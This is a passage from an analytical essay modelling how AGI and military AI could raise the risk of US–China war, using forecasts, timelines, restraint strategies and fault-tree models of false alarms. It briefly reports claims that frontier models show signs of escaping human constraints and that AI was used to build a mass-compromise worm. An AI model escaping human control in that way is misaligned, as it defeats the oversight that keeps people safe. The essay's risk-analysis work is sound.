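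In his analysis for IAPS, Delaney notes that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, China might be taken by surprise, which would be a missed warning in the terms of the example.

Events in 2026 have made the dismissal harder to defend. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* reports that Chinese policymakers had concentrated on immediate problems such as deepfakes and child safety until the hacking ability of leading models changed how they saw AI. A small team in California said it had used AI to build a worm that could compromise millions of accounts on WeChat, China's main messaging app. The day after Chen's essay appeared, China's internet regulator issued guidance that named "loss of control" as a core risk.

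In November *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, went further, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, though some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. On 27 November an article on the journal's website, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (Qiushi, 2026), repeated the warning and added that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints.

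Articles like these should change an estimate only a little. Suppose an analyst gives an 18% chance that Chinese leaders believe the United States will soon have a decisive advantage, and thinks such an article is 1.5 times as likely to appear if they believe this. The article would raise the estimate to 25%. If China instead did something costly that was ten times as likely if its leaders held that belief, such as moving a large part of its military budget into AI, the estimate would rise to 69%.

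The new Chinese warnings are also mostly about hackers and AI that nobody controls. Fear of uncontrolled AI could give China a reason to sabotage an American project, since a rogue superintelligence would threaten both countries. But it gives Washington the same reason to be careful, so the two governments have something to negotiate about, which they wouldn't if each feared only the other's victory. They have begun negotiating, and at a summit in September they agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In November, after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". But Beijing has rejected American calls to slow down (Rao 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*), which suggests that its alarm is limited.

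The events of 2026 have therefore probably done more to convince leaders that AI is dangerous than to convince them that the first country to reach AGI will dominate its rival.

### Would China believe an American promise of restraint?

Patell and Guest want the United States to reassure its rivals that it would not exploit a decisive advantage, a strategy they call restraint. They see two obstacles to making the promise credible.

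A promise of restraint may not hold, for two reasons. First, AI would change how much keeping the promise is worth to the country that made it. A loss of reputation or money that matters to the United States today might seem trivial if the country dominated the world. Second, the people in charge, or their aims, may change. A president who sincerely promises restraint can't guarantee what the next one will do, or even know how it would feel to hold such power.

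Spending money to prove good intentions also fails because an aggressive government would be willing to spend it too. Suppose an aggressive American government would value dominance at 100, and any American government would lose 10 in a preventive war. Both a peaceful government and an aggressive one would spend 5 on a goodwill gesture that prevented the war, and the aggressive one would have even more to gain from being left alone. Beijing would therefore learn nothing from the gesture. A penalty that applies only if the United States breaks its promise is more useful, but in this example it would have to exceed 100 to restrain the aggressive government.

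Patell and Guest suggest combining many partial measures. AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how a system should behave. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike. This requirement would need careful wording, because an attack by AI weapons might involve no soldiers and end within a day. One earlier bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week.

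A more speculative measure is a form of escrow in which the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word. Patell and Guest concede that a country with powerful AI might take the chips back by force, and they doubt that any politically acceptable deposit would be large enough.

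Delaney is more pessimistic about promises in general. He finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it once it had a decisive advantage, except perhaps building AI that refused to help overthrow foreign governments and blocked attempts to build a successor without the same rule. Even that would work only if China could check that the United States had no secret system without the safeguard. Chinese planners have presumably also noticed that the Trump administration maintained it needed no approval from Congress to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, which makes American promises harder to trust.

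But a signal can prevent a war without being fully convincing. Suppose Beijing would attack if it saw more than a 10% chance of being crushed. It sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States is on course to gain one if it is, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it. Multiplied together, these give 12.5%, so Beijing attacks. If American measures cut the last figure to 35%, the result falls to just under 9% and Beijing does not attack. If Beijing were 90% sure of each of the first two steps, the measures would have to cut the last figure to about 12%, which seems far beyond what they could achieve. Restraint is therefore most useful while China still doubts that a decisive advantage is coming, so the United States would do better to start early.

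Chinese observers may also misjudge who is making the promise. Patell and Guest cite research on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. The research found that Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. If they continue to see companies this way, a careless boast from an American company could undo much of the official reassurance. Not all Chinese observers share this view. Zhou, for example, sees deep contradictions within the American government over who controls AI, because the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk while American forces were reportedly using generative AI to select targets in Iran.

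### Should anyone warn leaders about AGI?

People who want governments to prepare for AGI have to persuade them that it may be near and that it may be very powerful. These are two of the four beliefs behind a preventive war.

Some restraint measures carry the same danger. If the Pentagon tightened oversight of secret AI weapons or rewrote its directive on autonomous weapons, foreign governments might conclude that the United States was close to a breakthrough. Patell and Guest think the benefits of more oversight probably outweigh this risk, because the change would be only weak evidence of a decisive advantage. Delaney lists raising China's awareness of the risks of racing as a policy only for people who prefer mutual sabotage to an unopposed American race.

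We can use the numbers in the table to work out when a warning would be worthwhile. Suppose a warning makes leaders less likely to miss a real decisive advantage but doesn't reduce false alarms, so they believe in a decisive advantage in 26% of worlds instead of 18%. If that belief still leads to war one time in ten, the risk of war rises from 1.8% to 2.6%. But informed leaders might have time to negotiate, set up inspections or agree to slow down. If that reduced the chance of war, given the belief, to below about 7%, the warning would make war less likely overall.

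Keeping leaders uninformed probably won't work for long. Delaney notes that China has capable spies and that American security probably won't keep them out. If Chinese leaders will learn about an American breakthrough anyway, it is better that they learn of the possibility years ahead than during a crisis over Taiwan.

The content of the warning also matters. The most dangerous version is "the winner will rule the world", which Rendall and colleagues worry could become self-fulfilling by pushing China into a race it has not yet joined. The claim is also doubtful. Sheehan reports that nuclear security specialists find it very hard to believe that superintelligence would let one country disarm another. A briefing that explained their reasons and the danger of losing control of AI would give leaders grounds for caution without implying that they must strike first. American and Chinese officials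 could compare such assessments in their new dialogue, though each side would have to wonder whether the other was understating its AI's capabilities.

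## How do AGI dates and takeoff speed change the estimate?

If fear of a rival's AGI can start a war, most of the danger falls in the years just before and after AGI arrives. Those years fall within the next decade if AGI arrives in 2028, but not if it arrives in 2050. Because people disagree about the date, an estimate for the next decade has to allow for both possibilities.

### Adding up over possible dates

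An analyst can estimate the probability of war for each possible arrival date, weight it by the probability of that date, and add the results:

P(war) = Σ P(AGI in year t) × P(war | AGI in year t) + P(no AGI) × P(war | no AGI).

The last term covers futures in which AGI doesn't arrive during the forecast period.

Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of arriving within ten years and, if it arrives, brings a three-year dangerous window that falls entirely within the decade. The annual hazard of war stays at the illustrative 0.5% outside that window. If the window triples the hazard, the ten-year risk of war is 7.7% with AGI and 4.9% without it, so the overall risk is 0.6 × 7.7% + 0.4 × 4.9%, or 6.6%. If the window multiplies the hazard by ten, the risk with AGI is 17.2% and the overall risk is 12.3%.

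| Chance of AGI within ten years | War, if the window triples the hazard | War, if it multiplies the hazard by ten |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.5% | 7.4% |
| 60% | 6.6% | 12.3% |
| 90% | 7.4% | 16.0% |

The estimate depends more on how much AGI multiplies the hazard of war than on the chance of AGI. If AGI triples the hazard, raising the chance of AGI from 60% to 90% adds less than one percentage point to the risk of war. Keeping the chance at 60% but raising the multiplier from three to ten adds almost six points. The chance of AGI can rise from 60% by a factor of at most 1.7, whereas nobody knows the multiplier to within a factor of three. Someone who is certain of AGI but expects it only to triple the hazard would put the risk of war at 7.7%, slightly below the 8.0% estimate of someone who gives AGI a 25% chance but expects it to multiply the hazard by ten.

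The probability of AGI matters more to the estimate for people who think it is tiny. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of AGI by 2043, under their demanding definition, at 0.4%. At that probability, the AGI window adds almost nothing to the estimated risk of war, even if the hazard is ten times higher during it.

The date of AGI matters a great deal in short forecasts but hardly at all over fifty years. The risk of great-power war over the next three years is 1.5% without AI. It rises to 4.0% if there is a 20% chance that a window of tenfold hazard covers all three years, and to 11.7% if there is an 80% chance. Over fifty years, a three-year window that triples the hazard gives a total risk of 24.5% whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2050, because the forecast includes all three dangerous years either way.

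### Current forecasts of AGI

AGI forecasts made in 2026 differ by more than twenty years. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that, if nobody deliberately slows progress much, by some point in 2027 an AI company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human team without AI. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually every task arrives before 2028.

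A panel of AI experts expects AGI much later. In an April and May survey reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it does come by then, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. That implies roughly a 20% overall chance of AGI by 2039 (80% × 25%). The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

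Part of the gap comes from definitions. The panel's AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical job, and cost at most five times as much as human labour. Most panellists must also agree that it exists. But AI that beats top experts at virtually everything is hardly easier to achieve, so most of the disagreement seems real.

American security officials expect AGI closer to the early end of the range. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners, 87% of whom had worked for the US government. Of those who answered, 63% expected AGI-like systems by 2032 and 80% by 2035. These figures are shares of respondents rather than probabilities, so they can't be used directly in the weighted sum. The researchers recruited through professional networks,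 so the sample may overrepresent people who already thought AI was important.

That survey does show how to turn a few answers into a probability for every year. Respondents gave the dates by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AGI-like systems would arrive. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues fitted a lopsided bell curve to each respondent's three dates, then drew years at random from the curves to get a combined distribution.

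Recent evidence favours the earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated it most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. For example, the median expert in the expert panel's survey expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

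The early forecasts have changed a lot, though. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November he thought 2027 likely. Such changes would greatly alter a three-year estimate of war but barely affect a ten-year one. Over ten years, raising the probability from the expert panel's 20% to near certainty adds about two percentage points to the risk of war if the hazard triples in the window, and about ten if it rises tenfold.

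### When the dangerous window opens and closes

The worked example puts the whole window inside the decade, but a government that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may act before its rival has AGI. Suppose the three-year window opens two years before AGI. If AGI arrives at the start of 2028, the window's first year is 2026, before the 2027–36 forecast begins. If AGI arrives at the start of 2038, the window opens in 2036, so the forecast must include some danger from AGI that arrives after the forecast ends. The window's timing depends on when the threatened government expects AGI, and that expectation may be wrong.

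No single event marks the opening. In his IAPS analysis, Delaney points out that even AI self-improvement comes in degrees, and that the United States could add chips and enlarge its training runs too gradually to prompt a Chinese reaction. He adds that vague limits can still deter. NATO countries don't specify what would make them shoot down a Russian jet, but Russia would probably send more jets if it knew NATO would never shoot one down.

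Unclear start and end dates for the period of higher risk affect the calculation less than they seem to. With a baseline risk of 0.5% a year, three years at 1.5% and six years at 1% both give a ten-year risk of 7.7%, because the extra annual risk adds up to three percentage points in each case.

The window could close because the weaker state catches up, because the leader gets so far ahead that an attack can't work, or because the two states reach an agreement they can check. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* suggests that AI-assisted arms inspections and automated negotiation are among the most promising ways to shorten the window. With a 60% chance of AGI and a tenfold hazard during the window, cutting its length from three years to two lowers the ten-year risk from 12.3% to 9.9%. Keeping the window at three years but cutting the chance of AGI to 45% lowers the risk only to 10.4%.

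### Why a medium-speed takeoff may be the most dangerous

Delaney sees a trade-off in takeoff speed. If takeoff is too fast, China may not notice until it is too late to act. If it is too slow, the United States may never gain a decisive advantage, so China has less reason to attack. A takeoff lasting months to years probably gives China both a reason and an opportunity. Some invented numbers show the pattern:

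| Length of takeoff | Rival notices in time | Decisive lead opens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few weeks | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| About a year | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Ten years | 95% | 10% | 10% |

Forecasts differ on where the world will fall on this scale. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' respondents expected superintelligence about five years after AGI-like systems. One of the simple models that Lifland and colleagues consult puts the gap at about one year, which is closer to the dangerous middle of the scale. That model assumes AI can speed up its own development through better software alone.

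A medium-speed takeoff is the most dangerous only if rivals wait to see a takeoff before they react. If Beijing became convinced that a takeoff would last only a few weeks, it would know that it had to attack before the takeoff began, and the fastest takeoff could then be the most dangerous. That would take unusual confidence in something nobody has yet observed, so most governments would probably wait, making a medium-speed takeoff the most dangerous.

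It also applies mainly to preventive war. Mistakes probably become more likely as takeoff gets faster, because leaders have less time to understand each new technology before the next one arrives. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* adds that in a fast takeoff even democratic leaders may think that elections won't decide their future, which would weaken one restraint on starting an unpopular war. With these effects included, the most dangerous speed is still intermediate, but towards the faster end of that range.

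A fast takeoff may be over sooner, which partly offsets the higher hazard. A tenfold hazard that lasts six months adds about as much risk as a tripled hazard that lasts two and a quarter years.

### How the size of the lead enters

Delaney argues that US supremacy over China would depend on the gap in capability between them, so reaching superintelligence a week earlier would not be enough by itself. A given lead in time produces a larger gap when progress is faster. At the historical pace, a six-month lead equals half a year of progress. Lifland and colleagues cite an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as it used to, which would make the same lead equal to a year of progress at the historical pace. At ten times the historical pace, it would equal five years.

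*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once the best AI also produces the fastest improvements, the leader's advantage can only grow. This seems too strong, because a rival can steal the leader's advances. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher built soon, and perhaps the model itself. Delaney's reply to this kind of argument is that China has fewer chips, so it might fall behind even with the same model.

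A lead in AI also has to become economic or military power. The essay *My AI Opinions* points out that AGI could handle much of its own adoption, such as fitting itself into a company's computer systems. Regulation could slow this, but the essay notes that it has delayed even Waymo's self-driving cars by only about five years.

An analyst can account for the lead by dividing the scenarios with AGI into those with a large lead and those with a small one. Suppose a large lead multiplies the annual risk of war by ten for three years and a small one leaves it unchanged. With a 60% chance of AGI and a 30% chance that AGI creates a large lead, the ten-year risk of war is 7.1%. If the chance of a large lead doubles to 60%, the ten-year risk rises to 9.3%. Information about chip stocks and the security of model weights could therefore improve the estimate more than another survey of AGI dates.

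### Observing an early AGI and causing one

A high probability of war given early AGI doesn't mean that early AGI causes war, because tension between the United States and China could both increase their spending on AI and make them more likely to fight.

Suppose relations are equally likely to be hostile or calm over the next decade. In a hostile decade, the chance of AGI arriving is 80% and the chance of war is 12%. In a calm one, the chances are 40% and 3%. Even if AGI has no effect on war, the probability of war is 9% in the futures with AGI and about 5% in those without it, because AGI is more likely to arrive when relations are hostile.

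In this example, a forecaster who sees AGI arrive early should raise the estimate of war risk, because early arrival is a sign of hostility. But delaying AGI without improving relations would not make war less likely. Likewise, the weighted sum gives a correct total if each conditional probability accounts for everything that can be inferred from the arrival date, but comparing two of those probabilities doesn't isolate AGI's effect.

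Policies that change when AGI arrives can also change the speed of takeoff. A pause could make takeoff faster once it ends, though *AI takeoff and nuclear war* suggests that a well-timed pause could help if governments used it to reach a shared understanding of the strategic situation. An analyst who models a pause by moving the same window five years later would miss both possibilities.

### War can delay AGI

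War can also affect AGI development. In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of war derailing AGI at 30%, an early estimate of this effect. They also suggested that AGI could lead to war, since a country like Russia might lash out if American AGI threatened its exports and military power.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that China might attack Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI, before either side takes AGI seriously, and that AGI forecasts tend to leave this out. It cites odds from the prediction site Manifold of about 22% for an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030, though its author thinks the first figure is a bit high. Estimates of how badly a war would damage chip supplies vary widely. One is that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, Taiwan's leading chipmaker, and another is that world microprocessor production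 would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years.

The essay accepts that an unrelated war is unlikely to start before takeoff if takeoff begins in 2027. The November forecast from Lifland and colleagues therefore weakens the essay's argument, while the expert panel's median of 2050 leaves plenty of time for such a war.

War might also speed up AGI if governments spent heavily on military research. *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, a small play-money market, put the chance at 18%. One commenter there expected such a war to be too short for extra research to make up for the lost chips.

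If war delays AGI, comparing futures with and without AGI can be badly misleading. Suppose AGI has no effect on war, but any war prevents AGI for the rest of the decade. If no war has happened by the start of the eighth year, AGI has a 60% chance of arriving then. With the usual 0.5% annual hazard, war happens in 1.5% of the futures with AGI and 9.6% of those without it. AGI appears to make the world much safer only because early wars prevent it, so those wars all fall in the futures without AGI.

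The solution is to compare the same years and exclude futures in which war has already begun. Among futures still at peace at the start of the eighth year, the chance of war in the next three years is 1.5% with or without AGI, so the comparison correctly shows no effect.

### Forecasts of war given AGI

No forecasting platform or expert panel seems to have published a large forecast comparing the chance of great-power war if AGI arrives early with the chance if it arrives late. The closest question is Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?* It is one of 33 questions in Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), which are generally conditional on AGI not having caused human extinction.

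An early estimate from 37 forecasters was 10%, with a range of 3% to 20%. When 36 people had answered, the median was also 10% but the mean was 13.5%, so a few gave much higher estimates than the rest. The later figure of 8% came from 60 forecasters.

A rough comparison is with Metaculus' *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?*, which had a forecast of 22% from about 3,300 people. *When will World War Three start*, a market that uses the same wording, requires at least ten million deaths and counts a country as taking part only if it has directly caused at least 1,000 deaths. The 22% implies a risk of about 1% a year. If the 8% covers only the five years after AGI, it implies about 1.7% a year, which makes that period look more dangerous than average.

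But the question is whether there "will have been" a world war, which could include one before AGI. If AGI arrived in April 2033, the February 2026 forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the 8% would cover more than twelve years. The implied hazard would be about 0.7% a year, and the period would look safer than average. The two forecasts also come from different groups of forecasters, and the one to 2050 already allows for AGI, whose arrival Metaculus users list among the factors that make a world war more likely.

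A better-designed pair of estimates covers a different outcome, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave this a 1% chance by 2050 if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

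This fivefold increase can't be applied directly to the risk of great-power war, because most such wars would kill far less than a tenth of humanity, and the question also covers catastrophes without any fighting, such as AI escaping human control. Experts also disagreed about what to attribute to AI. Some argued that AI would become involved in every route to catastrophe, so they might count a nuclear war over Taiwan as AI-related when others would not.

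Conditional pairs about war can have very few forecasters. One by will_aldred, in *US-China war before 2035?*, depends on an American sea-launched missile programme rather than AGI. Its six forecasters put the chance of war at 10% if the condition held and 4% if it didn't. When the condition came true, Metaculus annulled the second forecast. It annuls one forecast in every such pair, so forecasters never learn whether that one was right.

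Readers can also mistake a figure for a forecast of war because of how the question is worded. *AI Warning Signs*, a play-money market with very few traders, gave a 59% chance that before 2030 a state would commit or threaten aggression explicitly because of another state's AI advances. A threat alone would count, and neither state has to be a great power.

Even a large, careful pair of conditional forecasts would show only what forecasters believe, but it could reveal whether they disagree about AGI dates or about the danger once AGI arrives. A useful question would ask for the chance of a US–China war with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a fixed period, such as 2030 to 2034, if AGI arrives in 2029 and if it doesn't arrive before 2035. Both versions would assume peace until 2030 and equally hostile relations beforehand. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute have built four scenarios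 for 2030 that vary takeoff speed and whether countries cooperate or compete. Asking for the chance of war in each would test whether forecasters also think a medium-speed takeoff is the most dangerous.

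## How is inadvertent escalation through military AI modelled?

A war over AGI would depend on what governments expect AI to become, but a war by mistake could come from AI that armed forces already use. Analysts usually model such a war as a series of filters. False or misleading signals arrive every year, checks stop most of them, and commanders act on only some of the rest. Few of those actions lead to war. The yearly hazard from this source is roughly

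signals per year × share that pass the checks × share that commanders act on × share of those actions that lead to war.

Strictly, the product is the expected number of wars a year, but for small numbers that is almost the same as a probability.

### From false alarms to war

The best record of false signals comes from American missile warning during the Cold War. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* cites 1,152 moderately serious false alarms from 1977 to 1984, or 144 a year. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) describes how officers handled such alarms. When one kind of sensor, such as a satellite, picked up a possible launch, they held a Missile Display Conference to check it. If another kind, such as radar, seemed to confirm the launch, they called a Threat Assessment Conference. They would call a Missile Attack Conference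 and ask the president whether to fire back only if they were highly confident of an attack.

Between 1977 and 1983 the United States held 999 Missile Display Conferences, six Threat Assessment Conferences and no known Missile Attack Conferences. About 0.6% of the alarms therefore got past the first check. In one case, on 3 October 1979, officers convened a Threat Assessment Conference after a radar in Oregon mistook an object from space for a submarine-launched missile, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls*.

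Nobody has comparable data for the last two steps. In the table, commanders act on 10% of the alarms that pass, unless AI changes this, and 2% of their actions lead to war. These two figures and all the effects of AI are invented.

| | Signals a year | Pass the checks | Acted on | Yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold War alarm record | 144 | 0.6% | 10% | 0.17% |
| AI doubles the signals and halves the share that pass | 288 | 0.3% | 10% | 0.17% |
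| AI only doubles the signals | 288 | 0.6% | 10% | 0.35% |
| AI only halves the share that pass | 144 | 0.3% | 10% | 0.09% |
| As in the second row, but AI makes the remaining signals more convincing | 288 | 0.3% | 15% | 0.26% |

In the second row, AI doesn't change the risk. An analyst who counted only AI's mistakes would conclude that AI had doubled the risk, while one who tested only its filtering would conclude that AI had halved it. Evidence about just one step therefore can't show whether AI raises or lowers the overall risk.

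The steps can also affect each other. Doubling the number of alarms might exhaust the people who check them, so that more get through, or it might make commanders so used to false alarms that they act on fewer. Outsiders can't tell how newer software has affected either number, because NORAD, the command that runs American missile warning, has not released false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s.

### Fault trees

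Barrett and colleagues put these steps into a fault tree, a kind of diagram that engineers use to work out how a nuclear power station might fail. At the top is the accident, which here is an American or Russian nuclear launch in response to a false warning. Below it are the events that could produce it. If several events must happen together, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one of several is enough, the analyst adds their rates. In symbols,

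x = Σ xᵢ × pᵢ₁ × pᵢ₂ × …,

where xᵢ is the yearly number of false signals of type i, and the p's are the chances that each safeguard against them fails. If the signals arrive at random, the chance of at least one launch in a year is 1 − e⁻ˣ.

The tree has separate branches for calm periods and crises. In calm periods, a false alarm normally has to appear on two kinds of sensor before leaders consider a launch. In a crisis, one alarm that operators can't explain in time may be enough. Barrett and colleagues put the chance of a US–Russia crisis at most likely 2% a year, counting the Cuban Missile Crisis as the only one in fifty years, and assume that a crisis would last 13 to 30 days.

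On those figures, the two countries would spend about a tenth of one percent of the time in crisis, but crises would account for about half of the estimated risk. A day of crisis is therefore several hundred times as dangerous as an ordinary day, and ten years of good performance in peacetime would not show that an AI system is safe.

The average estimate is a 2% chance of inadvertent nuclear war each year, or 1% if leaders would never believe a warning in calm times. A 2% annual risk would imply an 18% risk over ten years, far above the illustrative baseline of 4.9% for all great-power wars. But the 90% range runs from 0.02% to 7% a year, and the absence of such a war so far hardly narrows it, because by Barrett and colleagues' test, 37 years without one would rule out only an annual risk above about 8%.

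One of the most influential inputs is the chance that leaders would launch after receiving a serious false warning. Barrett and colleagues found one relevant case in calm times, when Russian leaders considered responding to a Norwegian research rocket in 1995 but did not fire. They began by assuming that every launch probability was equally likely, and updating on that single case gives an average of one in three. They had no cases from a crisis, so the average there stays at one in two. A second calm-time false warning that ended without a launch would lower the one-in-three estimate to one in four.

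These launch probabilities reflect missing data more than anything known about presidents, and they are probably much too high. But the tree omits many ways the system could fail.

It also covers only nuclear war that begins with a false warning. A later tree, in Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, starts with fighting between Russia and an American ally. American forces join the fighting and cross a line, perhaps without knowing where it is, and Russia regards the crossing as grounds for using nuclear weapons. Great-power war has already begun by then, so AI that helps American forces avoid crossing the line would make the war less deadly rather than less likely. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, by Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, covers 14 interrelated scenarios, including some in which nuclear war is started intentionally.

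### Where AI enters

The next table shows where five military uses of AI fit in the model. It draws partly on a book chapter by Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, who describe six ways AI could make nuclear escalation more likely.

| Use of AI | Step it changes | How it could raise the risk | How it could lower the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Signals and checks | Mistakes an unfamiliar rocket for an attack | Identifies harmless launches sooner |
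| Intelligence analysis | Signals and checks | Produces false evidence that a rival is preparing for war | Finds contradictions that analysts missed |
| Decision support | Share acted on | Gives hurried leaders a bad recommendation that they trust | Finds a peaceful option in time |
| Autonomous weapons | Share acted on and share leading to war | Fire or cross a border without an order | Can wait for proof, since no crew is at risk |
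| Cyber operations | Signals and checks | Disable a sensor, which looks like the start of an attack | Find weaknesses before an enemy does |

AI could affect nuclear warning without being part of the warning system. According to Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence, and needed positive signs from only two of them for high confidence in an attack. A false intelligence report that Moscow was preparing for war, combined with a single faulty sensor, could therefore have produced that confidence. During a nuclear crisis, NORAD was also prepared to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, so a hacker who disabled a sensor could have had the same effect as a false launch signal.

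Checking one sensor against another works only if they fail for different reasons. If two sensors each independently give a false reading 1% of the time, both are wrong at once 0.01% of the time. But if one AI system interprets both, and a tenth of the errors come from that system, both are wrong about 0.1% of the time, roughly ten times as often. Something like this happened in 1980, when a faulty computer chip at NORAD generated warnings of a missile attack that no sensor had detected.

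AI can also change the time available. Barrett and colleagues assume that the time needed to resolve an alarm follows an exponential distribution, so the share still unresolved when leaders must decide is

e^(−w/y),

where w is the decision time and y is the average time needed to resolve an alarm. With their most likely values for the United States in a crisis, y is 3.5 minutes and w is about 20 minutes for a land-based missile. Only 0.3% of such alarms would still be unresolved. For a missile from a nearby submarine, w is about 3 minutes, and 40% would be.

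If AI halved the time needed to check a submarine alarm, the unresolved share would fall from 40% to about 16%. But if new weapons also halved the decision time, the share would return to 40%, because it depends only on the ratio of checking time to decision time. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) warns that gliding hypersonic weapons, which use AI to steer around sensors and defences, could cut a decision window of 15 to 30 minutes to under 10. Cutting the decision time from 20 minutes to 7 would raise the unresolved share of land-based alarms from 0.3% to 14%.

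Governments can also lengthen decision time through measures that don't involve AI. In Barrett and colleagues' model, the median yearly risk falls from 0.9% to 0.3% if both countries credibly keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts.

Autonomous weapons can fire without a commander's decision. In 2003, highly automated American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 after mistaking them for missiles. Nobody retaliated because both aircraft were on the same side as the batteries. If a similar mistake brought down a Chinese aircraft over the Taiwan Strait, Beijing would have to decide whether the shot was deliberate.

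### The Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN described a case in which AI analysis nearly led to a clash with China (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). According to the article, an intelligence report circulated across the American military that spring, during the war with Iran, stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

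According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command queried an AI chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly drew on public information and classified intercepts, and it misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI write up the result in the usual format for intelligence reports.

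The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the chatbot's mistake and stopped the operation.

In the model's terms, the chatbot's conclusion was the false signal, and the analyst was the first check and evidently let it through. Asking AI to write the report may have weakened the next check, because the familiar format apparently made the claim look like ordinary intelligence. Commanders then acted on it. The check that worked came after the action had begun, which the simple formula doesn't allow for. A modeller could add a term for the share of actions that nobody calls off in time.

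On 9 November 1979, a training tape ran by mistake on NORAD's computers. American bomber and missile forces went on full alert and the emergency command plane took off, according to *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019).

Almost everything known about the Chinese ship comes from unnamed sources. Four people told CNN about the planned interception, and two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. Only one said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

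Even if every detail is right, "almost started a war" is a judgement about how China would have responded to a boarding that never happened. It might have responded with a protest, sanctions or force. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, writes that the episode could have led to human extinction. That would have required the boarding to go ahead, China to respond with force, and the fighting to become an all-out nuclear war.

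People also make such mistakes without AI. In 1993 the United States wrongly believed that a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed it for weeks until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found nothing, and no war followed. How much risk AI adds depends on whether it makes false reports more common or harder to catch.

One near miss is weak evidence of how often such incidents happen. If one occurred in a year of heavy AI use, the underlying rate could plausibly be anything from one every forty years to more than five a year (a 95% interval). Suppose, using invented figures, that nobody would call off the operation in one case out of ten, and that one boarding in a hundred would lead to war. The resulting hazard ranges from 0.0025% to about 0.6% a year. The upper end is slightly higher than the illustrative baseline for all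 great-power wars.

Even this range assumes that the public knows about every incident. CNN learned of this one because people talked, and others may have stayed secret or gone unnoticed. Armed forces could narrow the range by recording how many intelligence reports use AI, how many they later withdraw, and how far each false report got. That would be hard now because, according to Schuler, different parts of the American military use different systems and have no single standard for checking what AI produces.

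### When AI agents break in

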